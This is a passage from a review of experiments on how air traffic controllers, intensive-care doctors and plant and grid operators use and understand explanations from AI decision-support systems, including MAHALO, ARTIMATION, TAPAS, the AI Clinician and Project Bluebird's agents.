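The project's official summary is *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results. It argues that if the algorithm behind the advice is poor, a clear explanation should make controllers accept less of it. Acceptance should therefore rise for good advice and fall for bad advice, and an average over both would hide the benefit. MAHALO could not test this because it included no deliberately bad advice. It also had only two scenarios, each of which every controller saw nine times in the main experiment, and the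 pauses for ratings gave controllers rest they would not get in real traffic.

Acceptance is a risky target for developers, because a team that kept whichever display produced the most approvals could remove the one number that let controllers notice a disagreement.

### ARTIMATION: the solution alone, a heat map or a storyboard

Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested more elaborate explanations, but for a genetic algorithm rather than a learned policy. A genetic algorithm starts with many candidate solutions, scores them, and combines and alters the better ones over many rounds. In this study, each candidate was a set of flight paths. The score depended on how long any conflict lasted, how far the aircraft flew and how many changes of direction the controller would have to order.

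The paper's abstract lists 10 experienced controllers and 11 students among the 21 participants, but its methods section lists 11 experienced controllers and 10 students. The counts in the methods section fit the numbers in the results. Seven of the experienced group were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The students were about to leave for their first posts.

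Participants saw three displays:

- The solution alone showed the new flight paths, the orders to give in sequence, and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where paths led to a conflict.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step. It could also include a less efficient alternative and a limit case, the solution that would still just avoid a conflict if the controller did not act straight away.

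The heat map and the limit case both show the boundary between safe and unsafe paths, which depends on the traffic. This boundary is useful to controllers, who can see from the end of a green area, for example, how long they can wait before turning an aircraft. But it isn't the algorithm's decision boundary, because a controller could read the heat map perfectly and still not know which of two safe solutions the algorithm would choose.

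For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the display for 30 to 60 seconds, and drew the solution they would give. Afterwards they answered questions about the advice. They had no other traffic to manage.

All 11 experienced controllers preferred the solution alone, although one also liked the idea of the heat map. They said the solution alone was simpler and let them decide faster. In the questionnaires, they also found it significantly more acceptable than either of the other displays.

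The students were more open to the heat map. They liked its colours and the freedom to work out their own solution, and their questionnaires showed no significant difference in acceptability between the three displays. Hurter and colleagues describe them as generally favouring the heat map. But for future use, six of the ten chose the solution alone, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

Students also reported more trust in the advice than experienced controllers did, whichever display they saw. In the interviews, experienced controllers tended to prefer their own solution unless the program's was better, while students gave the two equal weight. Students were more likely to doubt their own solution when the advice differed. Wrong advice could therefore lead a trainee to abandon a good decision, particularly if the advice comes with a persuasive picture.

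The experienced controllers may have disliked the explanations partly because they were unfamiliar. The solution alone looked most like the tools they already used, and they had only a short introduction to the other displays. Judging by recordings of their brain activity, they may have reacted more favourably to the storyboard than they reported, but the difference was not statistically significant. A longer trial could show whether their preference for the solution alone weakens with practice.

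The experiment has other weaknesses. Hurter and colleagues do not report whether the solutions that participants drew were safe or efficient. Nearly all the averages in their questionnaire tables are multiples of one ninth, such as 4.56 and 3.67, which suggests that the tables cover nine people instead of 21. The preferences from the interviews are easier to interpret.

### A second analysis with the opposite result

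Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, reported more encouraging results for the heat map. They left out the storyboard and compared the heat map with the solution alone. Their 21 participants were almost certainly the same controllers as ARTIMATION's. Their ages, jobs and division into groups match, and the researchers refer readers to ARTIMATION's public data.

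They estimated mental workload from electrical activity at the scalp:

workload = theta activity at the front of the head / alpha activity towards the back

Theta and alpha are ranges of brain-wave frequency. With greater mental effort, theta activity at the front of the head tends to increase and alpha activity towards the back tends to decrease, so the ratio of theta to alpha rises. This ratio was significantly lower with the heat map. The reduction was similar for experienced controllers and students, but small compared with the variation between people.

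Lower effort could mean that the heat map made the advice easier to understand, or that participants thought less carefully about the conflict, which would be worrying in a control room. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such displays could lead to fewer errors and quicker decisions, but they had no data on either, a limitation they acknowledge.

The two papers' questionnaire results conflict. Both teams combined the answers to the same two questions, which asked whether participants wanted to keep using the tool and whether they liked its interface. Hurter and colleagues found significantly higher ratings for the solution alone, while Cartocci and colleagues found significantly higher ratings for the heat map. A different statistical test could change whether a difference is significant, but it shouldn't change which display has the higher rating. Either the teams used different subsets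 of the answers or one of them made a mistake.

The later paper still reports, in its summary of the interviews, that the experienced controllers favoured the solution alone. Someone could probably resolve the contradiction by checking the public data. Until then, the heat map's popularity is uncertain, and the two papers should not be counted as separate experiments.

### TAPAS: learned policies in realistic simulations

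The TAPAS experiments came closest to having an operator supervise a learned policy. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues (2022) report three-day tests of two such policies with staff from Spain's air navigation service.

The first policy assisted flow managers, who work the day before the flights. Airspace is divided into sectors, and flow managers prevent any sector from receiving more traffic than its controllers can handle. The policy treats each flight as a separate decision-maker. For every ten minutes of simulated time, it chooses how much to add to the flight's ground delay, from zero to ten minutes. The researchers fitted a decision tree to the policy as a surrogate and used it to list reasons for each choice and for choosing differently.

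The flow managers thought the explanations were appropriate but sometimes hard to access. The tool also showed how the solution developed at every step, which they said they wouldn't look at during normal work. They wanted to see the effects on each sector, with totals such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected. The tree explained decisions about single flights because the policy decides flight by flight, but flow managers plan by sector. This is a clear case of the vocabulary mismatch that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, and a more faithful tree would not have fixed it.

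The flow managers also pointed out that they already relied on a program called CASA, which assigns delays without explaining them. They trusted it because it worked. This is a sensible reason to trust a program in ordinary conditions, but years of success are weak evidence of how it will perform in conditions that have never come up.

The second policy resolved conflicts in two sectors above Madrid. It looked ten minutes ahead and updated its decisions every 30 seconds, choosing among turns of 10 or 20 degrees, small changes of height or speed, and shortcuts to a later point on the route. The researchers deliberately did not explain to controllers how the network made its decisions. A table showed the aircraft involved, the time and closest distance of the conflict, its severity, and a ranked list of possible actions.

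Controllers learned to use the table quickly and asked for less information. They mainly wanted to know which aircraft were involved, how long until the conflict, how close the aircraft would come, the best solution, and when the aircraft should return to its planned route. Of these, only the time until the conflict and the time of the return indicate when to expect the next change. Controllers preferred a single solution, with others available on request, and found the table much more useful once it was on the radar screen instead of a separate one.

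Controllers tended to accept advice they disagreed with if it solved the conflict. Their approval therefore showed that they found the solution good enough, but not that they knew why the policy had chosen it or what it would do next time.

In some runs, the policy acted without asking, and the researchers made it malfunction. Controllers noticed every time and resolved the remaining conflicts themselves. Valle and colleagues had expected this from well-trained staff. The controllers were more worried that they might lose the skill to take over after years of only monitoring.

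Valle and colleagues conclude that controllers need solutions that work more than they need explanations. Their evidence comes from questionnaires, observation and discussion. Their tests can't fully support the conclusion, because the researchers did not compare versions with and without explanations or report how many people took part. Controllers might also ignore one explanation because it is poorly designed and still benefit from another.

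### Live work, training and debriefing

The ARTIMATION and TAPAS participants broadly agreed about when explanations are useful. ARTIMATION's controllers worried that studying one during live work would take time, hide part of the radar picture or fix their attention on a single conflict. A detailed explanation also gives controllers another task. CORDIS notes that advice alone can add to the workload, because a controller who would otherwise only have to find a solution must also compare it with the system's.

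Controllers welcomed the same detail in training. TAPAS participants wanted explanations while they were learning how the system approached problems, and seldom consulted them once they understood it. ARTIMATION's participants thought the richer displays had the most potential in training, where there is time to discuss why a solution works. Two controllers warned against introducing these displays too early, because students might copy the program before developing their own strategies.

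Developers of other systems have made similar choices. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a replay of past conflicts for instructors and controllers to review after a scenario. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) rules out showing an assessor every branch of an agent's decision tree in real time. Simpler cues can work while traffic is moving. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that controllers in Project Bluebird's think-aloud sessions recognised an over-cautious agent from the aircraft it marked as relevant.

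The main exception to leaving explanations until later is when the controller disagrees with the advice. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) found, according to Cartocci and colleagues, that explanations were most valuable when the advice conflicted with the controller's judgement or when the controller had to document a decision. They were often unnecessary when the advice matched the controller's expectations. Disagreement may come at a busy moment, so the explanation has to be very short. MAHALO's target separation is a good candidate because it is one number in a unit that controllers use all day.

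The table divides the information accordingly. The live column is based mainly on what controllers asked for in TAPAS, plus the target separation. The other column is a suggestion for teaching the decision boundary when there is time.

| During live work | In training or debriefing |
|---|---|
| The aircraft involved, the time to the conflict and the closest distance | Pairs of similar conflicts in which the system turns different aircraft |
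| One solution, with others on request | What would have to change for the system to prefer another solution |
| The target separation, if it differs from the controller's usual one | The separations the system aims for in different conditions, beside the controller's own record |
| When the aircraft will return to its route | Replays that show the last safe moment to act |
| A warning if the traffic is unlike anything in training | Examples of conditions beyond the competence limit |

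Support for this division comes mostly from people's opinions after a few hours or days with a prototype. None of the three projects trained controllers with an explanation and then measured their work without it. Researchers could have one group practice predicting the system's advice on both sides of its decision boundary, and give another group the same amount of ordinary practice. Both groups would then manage simulated traffic with the plain display, and some of the system's advice would be bad. If the first group anticipated more of the system's actions and caught more of its mistakes, controllers could benefit from the explanation without having to read it while aircraft were converging.

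## Experiments with clinicians and plant operators

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive-care doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluid, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) or both, and they often disagree about the doses. In two experiments, intensive-care doctors received advice from the AI Clinician, a policy that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on hospital records because a policy can't try out doses on patients. The records don't show how the same patients would have fared on other doses, so nobody can be certain that a recommendation is the best one.

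### Decision boundaries when the action is a dose

The AI Clinician divides a patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigns the patient in each block to one of 750 groups. For each group, it recommends one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. The decision boundary is therefore the border between groups with different recommended treatments.

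A patient belongs to the group whose average measurements are closest, as in the Voronoi cells that Deproost and colleagues used. If x stands for the patient's measurements and a and b for the averages of two neighbouring groups, the edge between them is where

‖x − a‖² = ‖x − b‖²

Suppose both groups have an average heart rate of 110, but lactate, which often builds up in the blood in severe sepsis, averages 2 in one group and 4 in the other. Heart rate cancels out of the equation, and the edge is at a lactate of 3, which a doctor could easily use. But the real policy compares more than 40 measurements, and a group can have many neighbours, so its edges can seldom be described so briefly.

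Crossing an edge may also make no practical difference. The developers chose dose levels that divided the records fairly evenly, and the third level of fluid came to only 75 ml over four hours. One clinician compared giving so little to "sprinkling water on her". A doctor would want to know when the policy starts or stops a drug and when the dose changes enough to matter, so developers could leave the other edges out of the explanation.

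The policy also often gives several treatments similar Q-values, so a display that shows only one dose can overstate its estimated advantage over the others. *Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping* instead plots learned Q-values on a grid of fluid and vasopressor doses for each of several types of sepsis patient, and outlines the best area. This area is large for some types and small for others. The outline shows how much freedom a doctor has to depart from the recommended dose, but it is not a decision boundary, because it separates doses rather than patients' conditions.

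Intensive-care doctors don't usually prescribe hourly doses of these drugs. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) notes that doctors normally set a target for blood pressure or urine output, and the nurse adjusts the dose to reach it. Even a perfectly accurate statement of when the policy raises the dose would therefore describe a decision that the doctor normally leaves to the nurse.

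### Prescriptions with and without an explanation

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested the AI Clinician's advice on 86 intensive-care doctors. After four practice cases, each doctor read 12 patient records on a computer and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. Each doctor saw different patients under four conditions: the record alone, the record plus the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the record plus the AI Clinician's recommended doses, and the record plus those recommended doses and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare prescriptions for that patient across conditions.

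The table shows how far the average dose moved from the dose that doctors chose with the record alone.

| Added information | Fluid, ml an hour | Vasopressor, micrograms per kg a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Policy's advice | 90 | 0.05 |
| Policy's advice and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The advice changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. The figures include changes in either direction, so they measure how much prescriptions changed, not how much closer they came to the advice. Doctors took an average of 83 seconds per case with the explanation and 79 without it, which suggests that they either absorbed the explanation very quickly or hardly read it.

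The explanation also did little to show where the decision boundary lies. It listed the five measurements in which the patient was closest to the group's average. In the invented example above, a patient with a heart rate of 110 and a lactate of 2.9 matches the first group's heart rate exactly, so heart rate would be listed first. Yet heart rate does not affect which of the two groups the patient belongs to, while a small rise in lactate would change the recommendation. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of list has little effect on doctors, but it did not test an explanation that gives the lactate threshold.

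Some doctors said that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated the usefulness of the explanations 2.2 and senior doctors rated it 2.0. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely, so ratings were again a poor predictor of behaviour.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

A treatment has several parts, and a doctor can accept some and reject others. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied this by asking 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from hospital records. The researchers had retrained the AI Clinician on newer data and picked moments when its advice differed from what most clinicians had done. Each participant saw the displays in the same order:

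1. No advice.
2. The recommended doses in a sentence.
3. The same sentence with a chart of the five measurements that had contributed most to placing the patient in a group.
4. The sentence with a chart of five possible treatments, showing the policy's score for each and how often clinicians had chosen it.

Participants chose whether to start or increase each treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it alone. They made the same choice as the policy for both treatments in about 42 per cent of cases, whichever display they saw, compared with 33 per cent when they had no advice. They rated the advice 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the chart of measurements than when they saw the sentence alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.1 points higher. Because the order was fixed, some of this difference may have come from growing used to the system.

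The recordings show why the overall rate of agreement hardly changed. Seven participants ignored the advice throughout. Three either followed it completely or not at all, depending on how sure they were, and two always accepted some part of it. The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. In 14 of their 36 decisions with advice, they agreed with the policy about fluid or about the vasopressor, but not both. Others agreed with the treatment but changed the amount, or gave the fluid immediately and kept the vasopressor in reserve for a couple of hours in case the patient didn't respond.

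Clinicians were sometimes less willing to accept advice when they couldn't follow the reasons for it. One participant couldn't see why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, should favour fluid over a vasopressor, and rejected the recommendation. Another had assumed that the policy was responding to the pressure in a large vein and had to work harder to understand where the advice came from. Both wanted to know why the patient's group had that treatment, but the chart explained only why the patient belonged to the group.

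Advice could also push people towards an option that differed from both the policy's recommendation and the choice most senior doctors had made unaided. The share of decisions matching the senior doctors' choice fell from 63 per cent without advice to 50 per cent with it, but only six of the 36 advised decisions that differed from that choice fully matched the policy. A study that recorded only whether people accepted or rejected the advice would miss this.

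For a dose, researchers can measure partial acceptance with a formula that Festor and colleagues took from earlier research on advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

If a doctor plans to give 100 ml an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150, the influence is 50/200, or 0.25. The measure becomes unstable when the recommendation is close to the doctor's own plan, because the denominator is near zero. It also ignores timing, so a doctor who agrees to give a vasopressor but waits two hours has an influence of zero for the first hour.

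### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

Unlike these two experiments, a study by Festor and colleagues included deliberately dangerous advice. The participants were 38 intensive-care doctors, who worked in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients and prescribed doses before and after reading the system's advice. The advice was safe for four patients and recommended an extreme overdose or underdose for the other two. The researchers invented all of the advice, so none of it came from a policy. The doctors then said whether they would stop the system if it were about to give the doses automatically.

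The doctors stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent for the unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion, and the 29 per cent does not. The doctors were under no time pressure, had heard that the system was untested on current patients, and were looking at extreme doses. Under those conditions, 17 per cent is a lot of unsafe recommendations to let through, although a senior colleague would probably have caught the mistake in some of those cases. Less extreme errors would presumably be harder to spot.

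A large screen showed the advice beside four explanations: how much higher the recommended treatment's Q-value was than the alternatives', the predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important measurements, and the three most influential training examples. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of the doctors looked. They made an average of 962 fixations on the screen when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. Fixations on the recommendation itself accounted for almost all the difference. The doctors looked slightly more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, but the difference was not significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a real one.

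This is weak evidence against explanations, because for any one patient the four explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or not, so they could not help a doctor tell the difference. Every doctor also saw them, so Nagendran and colleagues could not compare decisions made with and without them. An explanation tied to the decision boundary would have changed with the advice. For example, if the explanation had been that the policy recommends this dose only when blood pressure is below a certain level, a doctor looking at a patient with high blood pressure would have seen at once that something was wrong.

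### Improving on poor advice

A larger experiment suggests that doctors can benefit from advice without following it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used a model learned without reinforcement learning. It finds the 100 records most similar to the patient's, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. In a test on the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations scored better overall than the original doctors' decisions. The overall score alone would have hidden a competence limit, because the advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as those where the plausible treatments differed widely.

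The researchers then gave 228 critical-care doctors in the United States four to six complex cases, all but one with advice. Some doctors saw a single recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw up to three options to avoid. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment without seeing the advice.

| Advice | Doctors chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
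|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |

Doctors given a single recommendation made significantly better choices than those given a list of options to avoid. No kind of advice led to significantly better choices than no advice, so the experiment does not show that the system would improve care.

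The study does show how doctors improved on poor recommendations. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid of fluid and vasopressor levels and counted a choice as adjacent if it was one step from the recommended treatment. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8 per cent of choices were adjacent, compared with 25.5 per cent among doctors without advice, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. When the recommendation was good, 21.3 per cent were adjacent, compared with 48.7 per cent without advice. Doctors given poor advice were also much more likely to reach a top-rated treatment by moving one step than by moving farther. This may be partly due to the cases used, since a good dose is likely to be close to one that is only slightly wrong.

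However, the doctors chose the recommended treatment itself 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.0 per cent for doctors without advice, and the increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a simple recommendation left doctors free to think about the patient, whereas a list took up their attention. A few participants wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the case, and most of these had seen a single recommendation.

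In a related study of sepsis advice, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians disliked the system intervening in standard decisions, such as whether to treat low blood pressure at all. They objected less to advice on discretionary decisions, such as how much fluid to give. If this pattern holds, developers could concentrate on explaining where the policy changes the amount of treatment, because clinicians already have firm rules about when to start it.

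### A simulated formaldehyde plant

In process plants, the closest equivalent is an experiment by Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), reported in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. In a simulated control room, 47 participants dealt with faults in a formaldehyde plant. Only one of the two groups had a decision-support system, which detected problems and recommended procedures. The participants had varied backgrounds, so the results are not specifically about working plant operators.

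The system combines a dynamic influence diagram with reinforcement learning. The diagram is a network of causes, decisions and costs that calculates the likely results of each decision over time. The developers built it from expert knowledge and the physical equations of the plant. For a tank that could burst or collapse if its pressure went too high or too low, it calculated results ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps. The diagram works with ranges instead of exact values, so the developers added reinforcement learning to make the recommendations more precise. An operator might therefore see a procedure that came from the diagram with a setting that came from a learned policy. These would need different explanations, since an engineer can trace the procedure through the diagram but not the setting.

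The researchers measured workload with a standard questionnaire, and situation awareness with both self-ratings and questions asked during the task. They also recorded response times, accuracy, eye movements, heart rate and trust. They report that the system improved performance and reduced workload. The paper is inconsistent about situation awareness. In the abstract, they report that it increased, but in the introduction they warn that it may fall and that people may rely on the system too much. Both could be true if, for example, people felt better informed but could answer fewer questions about the plant, which is a good reason to report self-ratings and answers separately.

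The experiment compared a group that had the whole system with a group that had none of it, so any benefit may have come from the system's advice rather than its explanations. Within the supported group, Abbas and colleagues also compared participants who relied on the on-screen procedures, the AI's recommendations, or both. But these participants chose their own sources, and the more capable ones may have chosen differently from the rest.

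The researchers also trained a model to predict whether people would handle a fault successfully, based on their actions and the plant's data, and report that it was right 95.8 per cent of the time. They propose a system that would step in when it predicts that the operator will fail. Operators would then have to understand a second boundary, where the system switches from advising them to requesting control. That boundary would depend partly on their behaviour, so an operator who worked in an unusual but effective way might cross it without knowing why.

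### Comparing the three professions

The experiments used different systems and measures, so ranking the professions directly would mean little. But their working conditions differ in ways that affect what an explanation can do.

| | Air traffic control | Intensive care | Process plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes before a conflict | Advice covers one to four hours, but doctors may reassess sooner | Minutes once a fault develops |
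| Cost of an error | Aircraft too close together, possibly a collision | Harm to a patient, often hard to trace to one dose | Damage to equipment, possibly an explosion |
| Independent check | Radar shows whether the aircraft will stay apart | Examination or ultrasound shows whether the patient is likely to respond to fluid, but not which dose is best | Instruments show whether the pressure is recovering, unless one is faulty |

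An air traffic controller can check whether a resolution is safe without knowing how the system found it, whereas a doctor can recognise an extreme dose but has no comparable way to check an ordinary one. In the 2023 think-aloud study, eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient further, for example by raising the legs to see whether extra fluid would help. They trusted such tests more than the policy's data. An explanation could therefore state which test result would change the recommendation, but the AI Clinician could not do this because it does not receive these results.

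Several findings match those from air traffic control. MAHALO's fuller displays did not make controllers accept more advice overall, and explanations did not make doctors follow the AI Clinician more closely. Some controllers reduced an advised turn, much as some doctors accepted the fluid but changed the amount. Like controllers, doctors expected the system to agree with their own practice, and they became sceptical when it did not. Participants in ARTIMATION and TAPAS preferred a single solution, which fits the results of the 2026 sepsis experiment, although some clinicians in the think-aloud study liked comparing several treatments.

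The effect of experience differed between studies. Students in ARTIMATION trusted the advice more than experienced controllers did, but Nagendran and colleagues found no clear link between years of experience and how closely doctors followed the advice. In the simulated ward, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases and senior doctors in 28 per cent. A trainee in a hospital can often call a colleague before giving a drug, but a controller with two aircraft converging may not have time.

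TAPAS controllers also noticed every malfunction, while doctors let some dangerous doses through. The malfunctions were easier to notice, so this doesn't show that controllers are more alert. The TAPAS policy malfunctioned while controllers were watching the traffic, and an unresolved conflict stays visible on the radar. The doctors' patient was a mannequin, which doesn't get worse after a bad prescription. Even in a real patient, the harm might not appear until hours later, when it could easily be mistaken for the disease.

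## Operators' own assessments and regulators' requirements

Operators who watch a system and comment freely can raise problems that researchers running an experiment did not think to measure, such as a threshold that is too cautious. Their comments are weak evidence of whether they could predict what the system would do, but they show what operators look for when they judge it. European regulators have begun to set out what suppliers must tell the people who supervise such systems.

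### Controllers thinking aloud

Project Bluebird is a research partnership between the UK air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* reports sessions in which controllers thought aloud while watching two agents direct traffic in a simulated sector. Hawk follows rules that the project's researchers wrote with help from controllers and instructors, and it plans only its next instruction. Falcon is an optimisation program that plans routes for many aircraft together.

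For a selected aircraft, the display marked the relevant aircraft, those that limit where the selected one can safely and efficiently go. It also listed the agent's recent instructions and, for Falcon, drew the planned routes. The researchers chose this information after talking to controllers, who already think about traffic in these terms, so the vocabulary was unlikely to be an obstacle.

The marks helped controllers find a fault in Hawk. Hawk had treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster aircraft might catch up with a slower one. The controllers saw that the speeds differed by only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing". At that rate, the gap takes 25 minutes to shrink by 5 nautical miles. They concluded that Hawk was too cautious about aircraft catching up with each other.

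They had learned something about a decision boundary from a single case. If Hawk reacts to a difference of 12 knots, its threshold in those conditions can't be higher than 12. They couldn't tell how much lower it was, or whether it also depended on the distance between the aircraft. A second case in which Hawk ignored a smaller difference would have narrowed the range, and a written statement of the rule would have answered both questions.

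They were also baffled that Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that they thought it should already have allowed to resume its own navigation. To answer this "why not" question, the display would have had to show the condition under which Hawk releases an aircraft, but it showed only the relevant traffic and past instructions.

Controllers saw the benefit of Falcon's complete plans but found them harder to interpret than Hawk's behaviour. Part of the reason may be how Falcon decides which aircraft are relevant. If aircraft A is in B's way and B is in C's way, Falcon plans all three together, so C might turn because of A even though the two never come near each other. Drawing every plan shows what C will do but doesn't make the reason easy to find.

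Understanding an agent didn't always lead controllers to trust it. They didn't trust control that was safe but fell short of their professional standards, and one described growing more negative each time the agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. This reaction could be a matter of style, like the preference for familiar solutions in MAHALO, or a sound judgement, since early planning leaves more time to recover when something goes wrong. The findings are preliminary, and the paper quotes a few remarks without giving the number of controllers. The controllers only watched the agents, so it is unknown whether they would have intervened at the right moments.

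### Grading agents like trainee controllers

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme that NATS instructors use to assess new trainees on a five-month basic course. Trainees practise on about 30 simulator exercises and then take a final set of unseen ones. The researchers recreated both sets for software agents, leaving out radio communication and personal qualities such as resilience.

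For the final assessment, an instructor watches an agent handle three half-hour exercises and writes a report on each, with a grade and reasons for every area of competence. A separate assessor reads the reports and decides whether the agent is satisfactory in each area. The agent must be satisfactory in every area to pass.

| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
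|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with neighbouring sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The safety grades show why the instructors' comments are useful. Falcon never let two aircraft come too close, so a count of lost separations would have given it a perfect score. The assessor still failed it because on several occasions it had not ensured safety. Trainees learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed. For example, a controller might clear an aircraft to climb only to 1,000 feet below another one's level. An agent that lets the aircraft climb towards the other's level and turns it away in time also keeps the two apart, but a radio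 failure before the turn could cause a collision.

The written reasons also helped the developers improve Hawk. In the first round, the assessor noted three cases where aircraft had not reached the height agreed with the next sector. The rules were then revised, and in the second round every aircraft reached its agreed height. The developers also changed Hawk to identify conflicts earlier, and its planning grade rose.

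To check whether instructors agree, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven of them grade each of 19 recorded exercises, some performed by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. That is well above chance, but low enough that one instructor's opinion shouldn't decide whether an agent is fit for service. The instructors agreed about as much on agents as on trainees.

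Falcon lost marks for controlling partly because it chose highly efficient routes over orderly, repeatable ones. This suggests a practical reason for the distrust in the think-aloud sessions. Controllers who know the standard technique can anticipate an agent that uses it, even without an explanation, but that knowledge doesn't help them anticipate an agent that finds a slightly shorter route each time.

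### From hand-written rules to learned policies

Neither Hawk nor Falcon is a learned policy, but the same assessment can be used on one, because instructors grade only what an agent does and any agent that can send instructions to the simulator can take part. The other results apply less well to learned policies.

The controllers probably diagnosed Hawk correctly, because its rules came from people like them. When Hawk reacted to a slow catch-up, the natural explanation was that it was too cautious about catch-ups. A learned policy might give the same instruction because of a combination of speeds and positions that has no name. Developers would have to test the controllers' explanation of such a policy before accepting it, for example by running the policy on copies of the same traffic that differ only in the catch-up speed.

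A learned policy also has no list of relevant aircraft. Developers could produce one by removing each aircraft from the policy's input in turn and checking whether the action changes, but this would sometimes miss aircraft that matter. If two aircraft each block a left turn, removing only one doesn't change the action, so the display would mark neither as relevant. Developers would need to remove pairs as well, and watch for traffic patterns beyond the policy's competence limit.

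Learned policies are also harder to correct. Hawk's developers could rewrite the rule that the assessor criticised. With a learned policy, they would usually have to change the reward or the training conditions and retrain, which might move other decision boundaries. An instructor's approval of the old version would then be weak evidence that the new one is acceptable.

### Conditions during live work and history afterwards

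*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* describes another rule-based agent, Mallard, which gives each planned instruction an explicit trigger, an action and an explicit completion condition. For example, the trigger might be that two aircraft are more than 5 nautical miles apart laterally, and the action might be to resume the normal route. If wind slows one of the aircraft, the instruction comes later. A controller who can see the trigger knows part of the decision boundary in units that controllers already use.

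No short rule covers every choice Mallard makes between manoeuvres. For a given type of conflict, it tries a ranked list of strategies, such as moving aircraft to a parallel lane, descending one or climbing one. It simulates the whole sector for up to an hour ahead and accepts the first complete plan that is safe. Whether an aircraft climbs or descends can therefore depend on a third aircraft many minutes away.

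The conflict-history display could help here. It links each conflict to its type, the strategy Mallard chose and the resulting changes to the plan, and a controller can move backwards and forwards through the sequence. In one example, the display shows a conflict about 13 minutes ahead, when one aircraft would descend through another's level while too close to it. If the history also listed rejected strategies, an instructor asking why Mallard chose a climb over a descent could see that, in this case, the descent would have caused a new conflict.

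The designers intend the history for training and review, and propose a simpler display for live work. It would show controllers the planned routes, the points where the triggers should be met, the instructions ready to issue and any conflict alerts. The project has built prototypes of both displays but has not tested how well they work for controllers. Controllers and instructors who walked through Mallard's logic generally found it familiar, which is encouraging but is only weak evidence of how easily they could follow it in busy traffic.

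If Mallard finds no safe plan after three successive changes, it moves the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controllers that it has reached a limit. A learned policy normally returns an action in every state, however unfamiliar, so developers have to add a separate check to produce such an alert.

### Control rooms for power grids

The Dutch grid company TenneT uses GridOptions, the tool that offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), it covers only eight substations and calculates too slowly for anything but planning ahead. For *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (2025), Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested it in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it, one at a time.

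| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in 11 small tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in and acceptance of AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

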